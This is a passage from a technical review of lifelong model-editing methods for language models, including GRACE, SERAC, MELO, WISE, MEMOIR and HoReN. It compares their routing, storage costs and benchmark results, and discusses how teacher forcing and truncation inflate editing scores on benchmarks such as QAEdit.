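The first was T5, a question-answering model with 60 million parameters, edited on zsRE. A test on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, the dataset T5 was trained on, measured what it retained. The second was BERT, trained to sort United States Supreme Court documents into 11 topics. The edits came from cases after 1991, and the retention test used cases from 1982 to 1991.

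The third model was GPT-2 XL. GPT-3, a larger model, had written 238 short biographies, and annotators had marked the false sentences. Each edit's input was a biography up to a false sentence, and its target output was the matching sentence from Wikipedia. The retention test used ordinary web text.

The table gives scores before and after the whole sequence of edits. The T5 scores are F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, and the BERT scores are accuracy, both in percent. The GPT-2 XL scores are perplexity, so lower is better.

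| Model | Edits | Keys | Retention: before | after | Edited inputs: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, zsRE | 1,000 | 137 | 72 | 69 | 31 | 96 |
| BERT, court documents | 381 | 252 | 99 | 81 | 55 | 82 |
| GPT-2 XL, biographies | 1,392 | 1,341 | 15.98 | 15.84 | 132.7 | 7.14 |

No other method in the comparison balanced the two goals as well. Fine-tuning T5, with periodic retraining on all earlier edits, raised the score on edits to 99 but lowered retention to 27. On the biographies, ROME ended with a perplexity of 30.3 on web text and 103.8 on the edits. A simplified version of the memory editor SERAC scored 72 on retention and 31 on edits with T5, the same as the unedited model, so it seems to have changed nothing. MEND did badly on all three tasks, but it normally needs a training set of example edits, and Hartvigsen and colleagues gave it only the errors as they arrived.

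BERT's drop from 99% to 81% shows that frozen weights do not guarantee locality, because the model cannot give its original answer when a document falls inside an entry's radius. Some of the drop may come from the test itself. Hartvigsen and colleagues had merged three topics into others in the training data, for example by labelling First Amendment cases as civil rights, but the edits used the original topics. The unedited model's 99% score strongly suggests that the older documents mostly followed the merged labels. If so, the test would count it as an error when an edit also moved a similar older case back to "First Amendment".

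The biography result is impressive in a different way, because a single vector has to make the model produce a whole sentence. But perplexity, like a score under teacher forcing, does not show that GPT-2 XL would write the sentence unaided. Editing also slightly worsened perplexity on the sentences that were already accurate, from 8.7 to 10.0, which the table leaves out.

### When can edits share a key?

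T5 needed about one key for every seven edits, whereas GPT-2 XL needed one for almost every edit. Two edits can share a key only if they have the same answer, so the codebook needs at least one key for each different answer. In the biographies, every answer was a different sentence.

The zsRE edits could share keys unusually easily because they consisted of 200 questions in five wordings each, so 1,000 edits contained at most 200 facts. One key, for example, covers five questions meant to ask who designed the Queen Victoria Building, all with the answer George McRae. One of them, "Who was the Queen Victoria Building designed for?", asks about the client instead. GRACE could not detect this dataset error because the answer matched and the input was close enough to share the key.

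The small codebook is therefore weak evidence of generalisation. GRACE was given the answer to each wording and could widen a key's radius to cover that wording. A key that covers five wordings after five edits might have covered only one after the first edit.

Edits that share an answer can also need separate keys. The court documents covered 11 topics and could have needed as few as 11 keys, but they took 252. Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that these are long texts, so two documents on the same topic are less likely to fit under one key. Correcting a thousand separate facts, each once, should produce a codebook of nearly a thousand entries.

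### Why reworded questions miss

In a separate experiment, Hartvigsen and colleagues did test unseen wordings. They took ten wordings of each of 1,000 zsRE questions, used a random half as edits and held back the rest. The score on the held-back wordings rose steadily over 3,000 edits to T5, so GRACE can generalise. But the pool of edits contained an average of five other wordings of the same question for each one held back, whereas a user who enters a correction once supplies only one.

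GRACE did far worse on newer models. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used it to make up to 1,000 zsRE edits, one at a time, and got these scores in percent.

| Edits | Llama 2 7B: reliability | generalisation | locality | Mistral 7B: reliability | generalisation | locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 36 | 100 | 100 | 36 | 100 |
| 10 | 96 | 16 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 100 |
| 100 | 96 | 15 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 100 |
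| 1,000 | 93 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 100 |

Perfect locality is easy to get on zsRE, because the activations of its unrelated questions lie far from every key.

The 36% generalisation score after one edit probably reflects what the models could already do, since Llama 2 scored 36% on this dataset before any editing and Mistral 39%. Scores well below that are harder to explain, because a rewording that misses every key should get the original model's answer, which would keep the score near 36%. Some rewordings may fall within the radius of a different edit and get a wrong answer, or the way the test was run may be responsible.

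Wang and colleagues suggest that the last token's activation is a poor measure of a question's meaning. A GPT-style model uses that activation to predict the next word, and two questions with the same meaning can lead to quite different next words. T5's encoder reads the whole question in both directions, and researchers have long used such encoders to represent the meaning of sentences.

*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the distance between activations is misleading. An edit to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" should also cover "Pittsburgh is a twin city of", but not "The twin city of Portsmouth is". The Portsmouth prompt shares more of its wording and word order with the edit than the paraphrase does, and its activation is often closer to the edit's. If the Portsmouth prompt is at distance 3 and the paraphrase is at distance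 4, any radius that includes the paraphrase also includes the Portsmouth prompt.

One test compared edits from CounterFact with a paraphrase and an unrelated prompt that shared many of the same words. At layer 2, the unrelated prompt was closer to the edit than the paraphrase was in 46% of cases in T5-small, 10% in GPT-2 XL and 11% in Llama 2 7B. This became more common again in the middle layers. For models without a special token that represents the sentence, the test used an average over all tokens, so these figures may not hold exactly for GRACE's last-token keys.

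Misleading distances cannot fully explain why GRACE misses paraphrases. In tests by Rizwan and colleagues with 2,000 CounterFact edits, GRACE's edits worked on 14% of paraphrases in T5-small, where distance was misleading most often, compared with 0.3% in GPT-2 XL and 0.2% in Llama 2. In the latter two models, the paraphrase was usually the closer of the two prompts at layer 2, but GRACE still missed it, so the radius must have been too small to include it. Locality was 86% in T5-small and above 99% in the other two, which is consistent with the radius being too small in those models.

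### Choosing the radius

A larger starting radius covers more rewordings and needs fewer keys, but it also captures more unrelated inputs. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that a radius of 0.1 best preserved T5's original abilities. After 1,000 inputs, the codebook had 547 entries, which covered 60% of the held-out wordings. When a wording fell inside a radius, the stored value usually produced the right answer, so the failures came mainly from matching wordings to keys. A radius of 3 improved generalisation and shrank the codebook, but T5 kept less of its original abilities.

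The choice of layer also matters. With edits stored at block 2 or 4 of T5's encoder, the model kept both the edits and its original abilities, and the edits generalised well. Edits at block 6 hardly generalised and were often lost. Hartvigsen and colleagues think that GRACE works best at layers that place inputs with the same meaning close together.

Lin and colleagues measured the same trade-off in Llama 2 7B after 100 zsRE edits. The table gives generalisation and scores on two general benchmarks, in percent. The unedited model scored 49.6% on common-sense questions and 18.2% on writing code.

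| Starting radius | Layer 20: generalisation | common sense | code | Layer 30: generalisation | common sense | code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2 | 44.1 | 15.8 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 45.0 | 44.1 | 15.2 | 28.1 | 49.6 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 52.1 | 39.7 | 15.2 | 41.5 | 46.4 | 17.4 |
| 20 | 97.3 | 12.2 | 0 | 51.8 | 42.1 | 16.4 |

At layer 20, a radius of 20 covered almost every rewording but left the model unable to write code. The best compromise in the table is perhaps a radius of 10 at layer 30, which covers about two in five rewordings and loses a few points.

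Even at radius 20, the MMLU score hardly changed, and Lin and colleagues could not explain why. They scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each complete question and answer, not by having it generate text. Replacing the output at one token may affect this comparison much less than a generated answer.

The effect of a given radius also depends on the layer. With a radius of 10 at layer 10, the model lost its coding ability entirely and scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Lin and colleagues attribute this to activations in early layers differing little between inputs, so that the same radius covers many more of them.

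Wang and colleagues tried starting radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500 in Llama 2, and generalisation was low every time. The splitting rule explains how this can happen even with a large radius. If the first key has a radius of 500 and a second edit with a different answer arrives at distance 8, both keys end up with a radius of 4. As more edits fall in the same region, the radii keep shrinking and the starting value stops mattering.

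This is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' 97.3%, since splitting should have affected their edits too. The two groups edited different layers, and the edits may have been further apart in one sample than in the other. In any case, users cannot rely on a radius that worked elsewhere. Hartvigsen and colleagues suggest tuning it on outside data or rebuilding the codebook periodically. Tuning needs examples of rewordings and unrelated inputs, which GRACE was meant to do without.

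Later memory editors try to improve the matching. GRACE also does very poorly when models have to write free-form answers, a problem that better matching would not solve.

### Storage and lookup time

Each entry takes as many numbers as the layer has inputs and outputs, plus one for the radius. In T5 that is 1,024 + 512 + 1 = 1,537, so the 137 entries for zsRE came to 210,569 numbers, or 0.35% of the model's size. Larger models need larger entries. In the second linear layer of a Llama 2 7B feed-forward block, which has 11,008 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an entry takes 15,105 numbers. A few thousand edits would still take little space, but around 450,000 entries would take as much as the model. UltraEdit and StableEdit can make that many edits without making the model larger.

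The lookup also takes time. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that T5 ran 1.32 times slower with GRACE attached, and that this slowdown stayed the same as the codebook grew to about 4,500 entries, because the hardware compares the input with all the keys at once. But when Rizwan and colleagues timed the lookup alone in MELO, an editor that uses the same matching rules, it rose from 0.3 milliseconds with 269 entries to 2.1 milliseconds with 1,554. That is small compared with the running time of a large model, but the number of comparisons grows with every entry.

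Those 1,554 entries came from only 300 CounterFact edits, because Rizwan and colleagues had entered each edit in several wordings to improve generalisation. This multiplies the storage and crowds the keys together. By then, the matching rules had reduced the radius of 268 entries, and 301 of the inputs had been forgotten.

Sharing and splitting also make edits harder to undo, although Hartvigsen and colleagues list easy removal among GRACE's advantages. Deleting an entry restores the layer's original output for the inputs it covered, but it removes every edit that shares the entry. If adding the entry shrank a neighbour's radius, deleting it does not restore that radius, so the neighbour still doesn't cover the rewordings it lost.

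## Can other memory editors recognise when an edit applies?

GRACE can store an edit correctly and still fail to use it, because a reworded question may not match the stored key. Every memory editor faces this routing problem, since it must determine whether a stored edit applies to each new input, and which one. Missing a match hurts generalisation, because the model gives its old answer, and matching an unrelated input hurts locality. The editor can also pick the wrong edit. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, blame routing for the decline of earlier memory editors over long sequences of edits.

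### Training a classifier to recognise the scope

SERAC, from Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, keeps the edits as text and adds two trained networks. A scope classifier g estimates the probability that an edit z covers an input x. A counterfactual model h, which is a second language model, reads the edit and the input together and answers accordingly. SERAC finds the stored edit z* with the highest probability and applies this rule, where f is the original model:

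answer = h(z*, x) if g(z*, x) ≥ 0.5, and f(x) otherwise

SERAC's default classifier turns the edit and the input into vectors and treats minus their squared distance as the log probability that the edit applies. A probability of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a distance of about 0.83, so SERAC uses a radius, as GRACE does. Unlike GRACE, it learns a vector space in which related inputs fall inside the radius. This training requires a separate dataset of example edits, each with inputs that it should and should not affect.

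Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC on T5-large with ten zsRE edits at a time. Its classifier accepted 98.5% of simple rewordings but only 85.5% of harder related questions, such as true-or-false versions. It rejected 99.6% of random questions and 96.7% of deliberately difficult unrelated ones, such as a question about what type of ship USS Sumner was when the edit was about the type of USS Lawrence. The counterfactual model answered 98.7% of the harder related questions correctly, so most of the errors came from the classifier.

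Fact-checking was harder, with the classifier rejecting only 70.6% of difficult unrelated claims. Representing each text as a single vector may not capture the difference between 105,000 coronavirus deaths and 111,000. With a classifier that reads the edit and the input together, the share of unrelated answers that changed fell from 24.7% to 7.4%, but this classifier has to process every stored edit with each new input.

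SERAC's performance barely changed up to 75 edits, the most tested in its paper. Later papers usually test DEFER instead, a simplified version that replaces SERAC's second language model with a one-layer network. DEFER's reliability after 1,000 edits to Llama 2 7B was 3% in the WISE paper and 57% in the MEMOIR paper, so these results are weak evidence about SERAC.

### Matching an input to a group of edits

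MELO and WISE do not need to find the exact edit. In *MELO*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) train a small adapter for each batch of edits. The adapter is a pair of thin matrices, B and A, whose product adds to a frozen weight matrix W (a technique called LoRA). MELO also stores a key for each edit and groups nearby keys with the same answer into clusters. For a new key k, it finds the nearest cluster centre c, with radius r. Leaving out a scaling constant, the layer then uses

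W + BⱼAⱼ if ‖k − c‖ ≤ r, and W otherwise

j is the adapter listed for the closest key in that cluster. One adapter can hold 100 edits, so an input matched to the wrong edit may still get the right answer if the correct edit is in the same batch. But the clusters grow and shrink much as GRACE's entries do, and when a cluster shrinks, MELO deletes the edits left outside it.

After zsRE edits to T5-small, MELO scored an F1 of 97 on held-out rewordings and kept T5's score of 72 on its original questions. As in the GRACE experiments, the edits included other wordings of the same questions, which makes this an easy test of generalisation. The adapters for 1,000 edits had only 0.12 million parameters, not counting the stored keys. In its longest sequence of edits, MELO made the same 1,392 biography corrections to GPT-2 XL as in the GRACE test. Perplexity on the edits fell to 1.04, compared with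 7.14 for GRACE, but perplexity on ordinary text ended higher, at 17.45 compared with 15.84.

WISE makes a copy W′ of the second linear layer in one late feed-forward block and edits only the copy. It routes by how differently the two matrices treat the input:

output = W′k if ‖(W′ − W)k‖ > ε, and Wk otherwise

WISE sets the threshold ε to the lowest score any edit had when it was made. During editing, extra terms in the loss push the scores of edits above 20 and those of unrelated text below 5, with a gap of at least 10 between them. WISE therefore needs unrelated text for training. The threshold can only fall as edits accumulate, and a lower threshold lets more unrelated inputs through. Later edits also change W′, so an earlier edit's score may drop below the threshold.

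When Wang and colleagues removed the routing terms and made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 2 7B, locality fell from 100% to 72%, but reliability rose from 77% to 84% and generalisation from 72% to 79%. So training the copy to separate edits from other inputs seems to make it somewhat worse at storing the edits.

To reduce interference, WISE splits the edits into two groups and trains each in its own copy of W′. It changes a random 20% of the entries in each copy, so on average 4% of entries change in both. It then merges the copies with TIES, which drops the smallest changes, chooses one sign for each entry and averages only the changes with that sign. When Wang and colleagues merged two groups of 50 edits, reliability was 85% with TIES and 63% with plain averaging. Some overlap between the entries changed in each copy also helped, perhaps because shared entries make the copies easier to combine.

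For longer sequences, WISE can keep several side copies and use the one with the highest score. After 3,000 edits, it chose the right copy only about 60% of the time. Reliability and generalisation averaged about 60%, rising to 72.5% when the test always supplied the right copy, so routing errors explained only some of the failures. Training each new copy to stay inactive on a sample of older edits raised routing accuracy to nearly 88%.

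### Using activation patterns as fingerprints

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, add a separate matrix Wₘ, which starts at zero, beside the original layer. They give each prompt a mask that selects which columns of Wₘ it can use. In Llama 3 8B, MEMOIR builds the mask in three steps:

1. Average the layer's input over all the prompt's tokens, and subtract the average for 100 unrelated prompts.
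2. Mark the 4,096 largest of the 14,336 entries.
3. Move the marks to new positions with a fixed shuffle, which is the same for every prompt.

An edit changes only the marked columns, and MEMOIR stores its mask. For a new prompt, MEMOIR finds the stored mask M* that shares the most marks with the prompt's own mask. The rule is

output = Wk + Wₘ(M* ⊙ k) if they share at least 40% of their marks, and Wk otherwise

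where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Two random masks of this size would share about 29% of their marks. The edits therefore don't have separate storage, and after 1,000 edits an average column has taken part in nearly 300 of them.

When Wang and colleagues skipped the matching step and used each prompt's own mask, generalisation after 1,000 edits fell from 85% to 77% and locality from 100% to 68%. When they gave each exact input its own arbitrary mask, reliability was 95% but generalisation was only 31%, because rewordings no longer had similar masks.

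After 15,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMOIR scored 87% on reliability, 78% on generalisation and 98% on locality. Its matrix contains 58.7 million numbers regardless of how many edits it holds, and each stored mask adds less than two kilobytes.

### HoReN compares directions

HoReN starts from GRACE's list of keys and values but ignores the length of each key. It also borrows from Hopfield networks, a kind of memory in which an input moves step by step towards the stored pattern it most resembles. For a new prompt, HoReN does the following:

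1. It averages the layer's inputs over the last 60% of the prompt's tokens and scales the result to length 1. This is the query q.
2. It gives each stored key kᵢ a weight proportional to exp(20 q·kᵢ), adds up the weighted keys and scales the sum to length 1. This is u.
3. It replaces q by 0.9q + 0.1u, again scaled to length 1.
4. It finds the key with the largest q·kᵢ. If this exceeds a threshold, HoReN adds the matching value to the layer's output at the last prompt token. Otherwise it changes nothing.

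The threshold is 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.55 for Qwen2.5 7B. HoReN uses the same routing when an edit arrives. If the edit matches an entry with the same answer, HoReN trains that entry's value further. Otherwise, it adds a new entry. The new entry's key is the query as it was before step 3, so that new keys do not drift towards old ones.

If Messi changes clubs again, HoReN keeps both the old and new answers under identical keys, and the rule doesn't determine which one it retrieves. Fang and colleagues leave such conflicts to future work.

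The parts were tested separately on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 zsRE edits. Generalisation was 7% with GRACE's matching, 33% after scaling keys and queries to length 1, and 93% after also adding the Hopfield step. Locality stayed at 99% or above in all three cases, but using the Hopfield step without the scaling reduced it to 7%.

The 60-point gain from the Hopfield step is surprisingly large. Moving a tenth of the way towards another vector can turn the query by at most about 6.4 degrees. If one key has nearly all the weight, a query needs a starting cosine of about 0.82 with that key to pass the 0.85 threshold after the step. The step therefore works much like a slightly lower threshold, and most rewordings would have to start between about 0.82 and 0.85 to explain the gain. Testing a lower threshold without the Hopfield step would show whether the step itself matters.

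### Why crowding makes routing harder

A reworded prompt's representation points in nearly the same direction as the original's. Fang and colleagues argue that this small difference does no harm when few keys are stored, but that when many are stored, another edit's key may be closer to the rewording than the correct one. In their test without the Hopfield step, generalisation fell from 41% with 100 edits to 33% with 1,000, which fits this explanation.

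Crowding can also weaken the Hopfield step. Suppose the right key has a cosine of 0.8 with the query and every other key has 0.3. The right key gets 96% of the weight when 1,000 keys are stored, but only 31% when 50,000 are stored, because the small weights of the other keys add up.

Repeating the step does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues prove that the standard Hopfield update always settles at a fixed point where the query is a weighted average of stored keys, even if no edit applies to the query. In their tests, locality fell from about 95% with two steps to 60% with four and 7% with eight or more.

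GRACE's rule already missed most rewordings on Llama 3.1 with 100 edits. Its generalisation was 6% then and still 6% with 10,000 edits, so crowding does not explain its failure here.

The table gives HoReN's results in percent. SEA-LION is a Qwen-based model, and the DeepSeek model is a version of Llama 3.1.

| Model and benchmark | Edits | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
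| Llama 3 8B, zsRE | 1,000 | 99 | 84 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zsRE | 10,000 | 99 | 92 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zsRE | 50,000 | 99 | 91 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, zsRE | 10,000 | 100 | 93 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, zsRE | 10,000 | 99 | 89 | 99 |
| SEA-LION 32B, zsRE | 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 97 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, zsRE | 10,000 | 99 | 66 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WikiBigEdit | 3,000 | 99 | 75 | 63 |

On Llama 3.1, generalisation remained stable through 50,000 edits, but locality fell steadily. The original weights never change, so the likely cause is false matches with the growing list of keys. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, so Fang and colleagues attached HoReN to an attention layer instead, and they attribute the weaker generalisation to this change.

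WikiBigEdit is the hardest test of routing here, because its unrelated questions share subjects with the edits and involve similar relations. HoReN changed the answers to more than a third of these questions, so its near-perfect locality on zsRE is clearly due in large part to easy questions. AlphaEdit did much worse than HoReN on WikiBigEdit, with a locality of 17%.

Fang and colleagues also tested edits whose answers are whole passages. They scored the output with ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in word sequences with the reference text. On the original questions, HoReN's score fell from 0.55 with 10 edits to 0.38 with 500. The score for UnKE, an editor designed for such passages, fell from 0.43 to 0.21.

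### What the editors need, and how far their scores compare

| Editor | Longest sequence in its own paper | Data beyond the edits | Added size | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 75, T5-large | Example edits with related and unrelated inputs | 0.5 GB, mostly fixed | 5 ms on 87 ms for unrelated inputs |
| MELO | 1,392, GPT-2 XL | None | 0.12 million numbers per 1,000 edits (T5-small) | – |
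| WISE | 3,000, Llama 2 7B | Unrelated text | 0.64% of the model per side copy | 3%, or 7% with several copies |
| MEMOIR | 15,000, Llama 3 8B | 100 unrelated prompts, barely needed | 58.7 million numbers, plus masks | – |
| HoReN | 50,000, Llama 3.1 8B | None for training | 4.1 million numbers per 1,000 edits, plus keys | 100 ms per query, against 30 ms for WISE |

MEMOIR and HoReN avoid training on extra data, but each needs a threshold suited to the model. Choosing a good threshold requires some reworded questions and some unrelated ones.

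HoReN's reported size excludes its keys, and Fang and colleagues say that including them would roughly double it. But their description suggests that the keys are inputs to the second linear layer. If so, each key has 14,336 entries in Llama 3.1 8B, while each value has 4,096, and the total size would be about 4.5 times the reported figure. HoReN would then become larger than WISE's single side copy after about 3,200 edits, instead of the 14,000 to 15,000 that Fang and colleagues estimate.

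The MEMOIR and HoReN papers both report results for 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, but neither tests the other's editor. Each cell gives reliability, generalisation and locality as percentages.

| Editor | MEMOIR paper | HoReN paper |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100 / 37 / 100 | 99 / 2 / 100 |
| WISE | 66 / 64 / 100 | 55 / 54 / 99 |
| AlphaEdit | 84 / 77 / 56 | 98 / 92 / 78 |
| MEMOIR | 94 / 85 / 100 | – |
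| HoReN | – | 99 / 84 / 100 |

MEMOIR and HoReN look about equal, but the same baseline's score can differ by 35 points between their papers. Scoring may explain much of the gap for GRACE. Its 37% is about what unedited Llama 3 scores under token matching, so most rewordings probably matched none of GRACE's stored entries. In the HoReN tests, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, so an answer that starts with the wrong words can lose nearly all its credit. The HoReN tests still give credit for single tokens and stop each answer at the length of the target, which makes them easier than tests that require a complete answer.

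## Do edits hold when the question is reworded or answered freely?

The usual test of an edit gives the model a great deal of help that a user asking a question would not. Researchers repeat the exact question used for the edit, feed in the correct earlier tokens of the answer (teacher forcing), stop the output at the length of the target, and give credit for each matching token. Yang and colleagues, whose sequential tests ruined most models within 1,000 edits, also measured how much this help matters after a single edit, when accumulated damage cannot explain a failure.

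### QAEdit and free answers

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three existing collections: Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). GPT-4 identified the subject of each question, which some editors need, and wrote a paraphrase. One edit gives "Horacio Coppola" as the answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and its paraphrase is "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" The unrelated questions come from zsRE. For each model, the team kept only the questions it had answered wrongly before editing, which left between 10,213 and 12,715.

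In the free test, the model received a short instruction followed by the question, then wrote until it produced a stop mark, such as a full stop or a line break. GPT-4o-mini judged the whole answer right or wrong. In a preliminary trial on Llama 2 7B, six editors averaged 38.5% on this test, compared with 96.8% under customary scoring. The table gives reliability on QAEdit for all three models, in percent, with the customary score before the free score.

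| Editor | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100 / 61.1 | 100 / 56.2 | 100 / 56.0 |
| MEND | 94.2 / 33.3 | 90.3 / 54.4 | – |
| r-ROME | 95.5 / 58.5 | 84.5 / 55.5 | 98.7 / 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 / 55.2 | 85.0 / 56.3 | 96.7 / 64.9 |
| GRACE | 98.3 / 1.2 | 99.1 / 1.8 | 99.9 / 1.8 |
| WISE | 99.8 / 21.6 | 97.9 / 2.4 | 91.0 / 12.1 |

The new benchmark, QAEdit, explains little of the gap, because reliability also falls sharply on zsRE and CounterFact. Average reliability under the usual scoring is about 96% on all three benchmarks. With free answers, it falls to 38.9% on QAEdit, 43.8% on zsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact. Damage to the rest of the model does not explain the gap either. On QAEdit, locality with free answers was about 85% or higher for every editor and model except FT-M on Llama 3, which scored 61.0%.

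### Where the points go

Yang and colleagues then changed the test conditions separately, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 8B. The table orders their results to show how reliability falls as each kind of help is removed. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Test conditions | FT-M | r-ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
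| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| No cut at the target's length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Adding only the instruction "Please answer the question", with "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, lowered the scores of four of the editors by 5 to 7 points and GRACE's by 59. Instructions like this usually improve the answers of unedited Llama 3.

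Removing teacher forcing lowered the scores of FT-M, r-ROME and MEMIT by another 8 to 14 points, and that of WISE by 25. With the bare question, only WISE lost more than 4 points. Teacher forcing seems to matter most when the prompt has changed enough to make the first token uncertain, because one wrong token can lead to others. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who wrote "If I Were a Boy", whose target is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token given the correct preceding tokens, and produces "Beyoncé Jean is Toby Gad". Without teacher forcing, it writes "Beyoncé is the writer".

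Token matching gives partial credit to wrong answers. "Beyoncé Jean is Toby Gad" scores 60% because three of its five tokens match the target, though a judge would give it zero. Replacing token matching with the judge lowered scores by 5 to 11 points, except for GRACE's, which was already close to zero.

When answers were no longer cut at the target's length, scores fell by 17 to 23 points for FT-M, r-ROME and MEMIT, and by 37 for WISE. For the QAEdit question "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?", the target is "April 1st", but the edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A test that keeps only the first two words would mark this answer fully correct.

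Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe flaw, because it reveals the answer's length as well as its content. When they separate the two, length matters more than content for every editor except GRACE. The score for free answers therefore partly measures whether a model stops at the right point. Another edited model correctly answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", then kept repeating the name. The judge's instructions count repetition as an error, although a simple rule could trim it. The study doesn't report how many failures were repetitions and how many were false statements like the one about April Fools' Day.

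### Why GRACE and WISE fall furthest

Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results of both memory editors mainly to what the models write after the correct answer. WISE's largest loss came when the cut-off was removed, which fits this explanation. With the bare question, removing it lowered WISE's score from 70.0% to 4.6%. For all five editors, an edit's target contains only the answer, so editing probably does little to train the model to stop there. WISE may lose more than the others because its edited copy of the layer can stay active while the model keeps writing, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

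GRACE loses most of its score earlier. The instruction adds "A:" after the question, which changes the prompt's last token and therefore GRACE's key. The new key probably falls outside the stored radius, so the model gives its old answer, which is wrong because QAEdit contains only questions the model had failed. Such an answer still earns some credit from token matching under teacher forcing, which would explain the 41.2%. With the bare question, where GRACE finds its entry, it scored 99.2% with the cut-off and 30.1% without it. Continuing past the answer therefore lowers GRACE's score too, but in the full free test GRACE rarely gives the edited answer in the first place.

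### Reworded questions

The paraphrases test whether an edit still works when the question is reworded. The table shows generalisation scores on QAEdit, again with the customary score first and the free score second.

| Editor | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 96.6 / 56.0 | 86.2 / 50.3 | 98.8 / 57.6 |
| MEND | 90.0 / 32.8 | 89.5 / 51.6 | – |
| r-ROME | 74.4 / 41.1 | 73.5 / 43.5 | 86.5 / 57.0 |
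| MEMIT | 79.1 / 45.0 | 78.8 / 48.5 | 88.6 / 56.6 |
| GRACE | 38.3 / 8.7 | 42.1 / 8.0 | 36.6 / 10.3 |
| WISE | 87.7 / 12.2 | 90.6 / 6.4 | 87.6 / 13.8 |

Letting the model answer freely lowers scores more than rewording the question does. Averaged over all editors and models, the free-answer score is 38.9% on the original questions and 35.1% on the paraphrases. Editors differ, though, with r-ROME losing 12 to 17 points on paraphrases and FT-M losing at most 6.

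On Llama 3, GRACE's free score is higher on paraphrases (10.3%) than on the questions used for the edits (1.8%). This is probably because Yang and colleagues chose only questions that Llama 3 had failed. Llama 3 may have known some of the answers when asked differently, and GRACE leaves the model's output unchanged when it finds no matching edit. On zsRE, where they did not filter out questions the model already knew, GRACE scores about 3% on both.

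CounterFact's older scoring, which only compares two probabilities, misses many failures on paraphrases. ROME scored at least 96% on generalisation under this scoring in the original experiments. When Yang and colleagues required matching tokens, r-ROME scored between 42% and 47% on CounterFact's paraphrases, even with teacher forcing. They also used different models, so the scoring may not explain the whole difference.

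An edit that holds under one paraphrase can still be fragile. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) systematically varies the wording of prompts and measures the model's uncertainty across the variations. Single edits consistently raised this uncertainty, both with least-squares editors and with other methods that change the weights.

### How authors of editing methods responded

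Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues had already found, in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, that scores for longer texts were barely related to the usual short-answer scores. But the QAEdit study changed how people test editors. In March 2025, EasyEdit, the toolkit Yang and colleagues had used to run the editors, added their evaluation as an alternative to teacher forcing. *EtCon* (2025) follows the same design, and *CrispEdit* (2026) uses almost the same prompt for its judge. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) tests answers generated without teacher forcing as one of its core measures.

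The closest thing to a rebuttal is *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), whose first two authors also developed UltraEdit. Gu and colleagues agree that teacher forcing inflates scores, but they argue that the judge's verdicts are biased because most targets in editing benchmarks have fewer than five tokens, while the judge may have to assess an output of up to 512.

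They also propose a multiple-choice test that asks the model to choose between the new answer and its old one. The table gives their results, in percent, after 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B. The last column shows how often the model chose the new answer.

| Editor | Teacher forcing | Exact match, no teacher forcing | Judge | Judge, paraphrase | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 33.9 | 33.7 |
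| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 77.8 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 52.0 | 37.3 |

Even after 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit holds up far better here than the older editors did on QAEdit. RLEdit and UltraEdit lose much of their apparent success when the model answers freely, and nearly all of it in multiple choice. When the question was asked directly, RLEdit typically made the new answer over 3,000 times as probable as the old one, but the model still preferred the old answer when both were shown.

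Gu and colleagues conclude that such edits copy the target without replacing the model's existing belief. A narrower explanation, based on where each method takes its key, may be enough. AlphaEdit takes its key at the subject's last token, which comes before the list of options, so a new format after the question barely affects it. UltraEdit takes its key where the answer begins, so the options change the key and its edits could fail to activate in the new format, much as GRACE's do.

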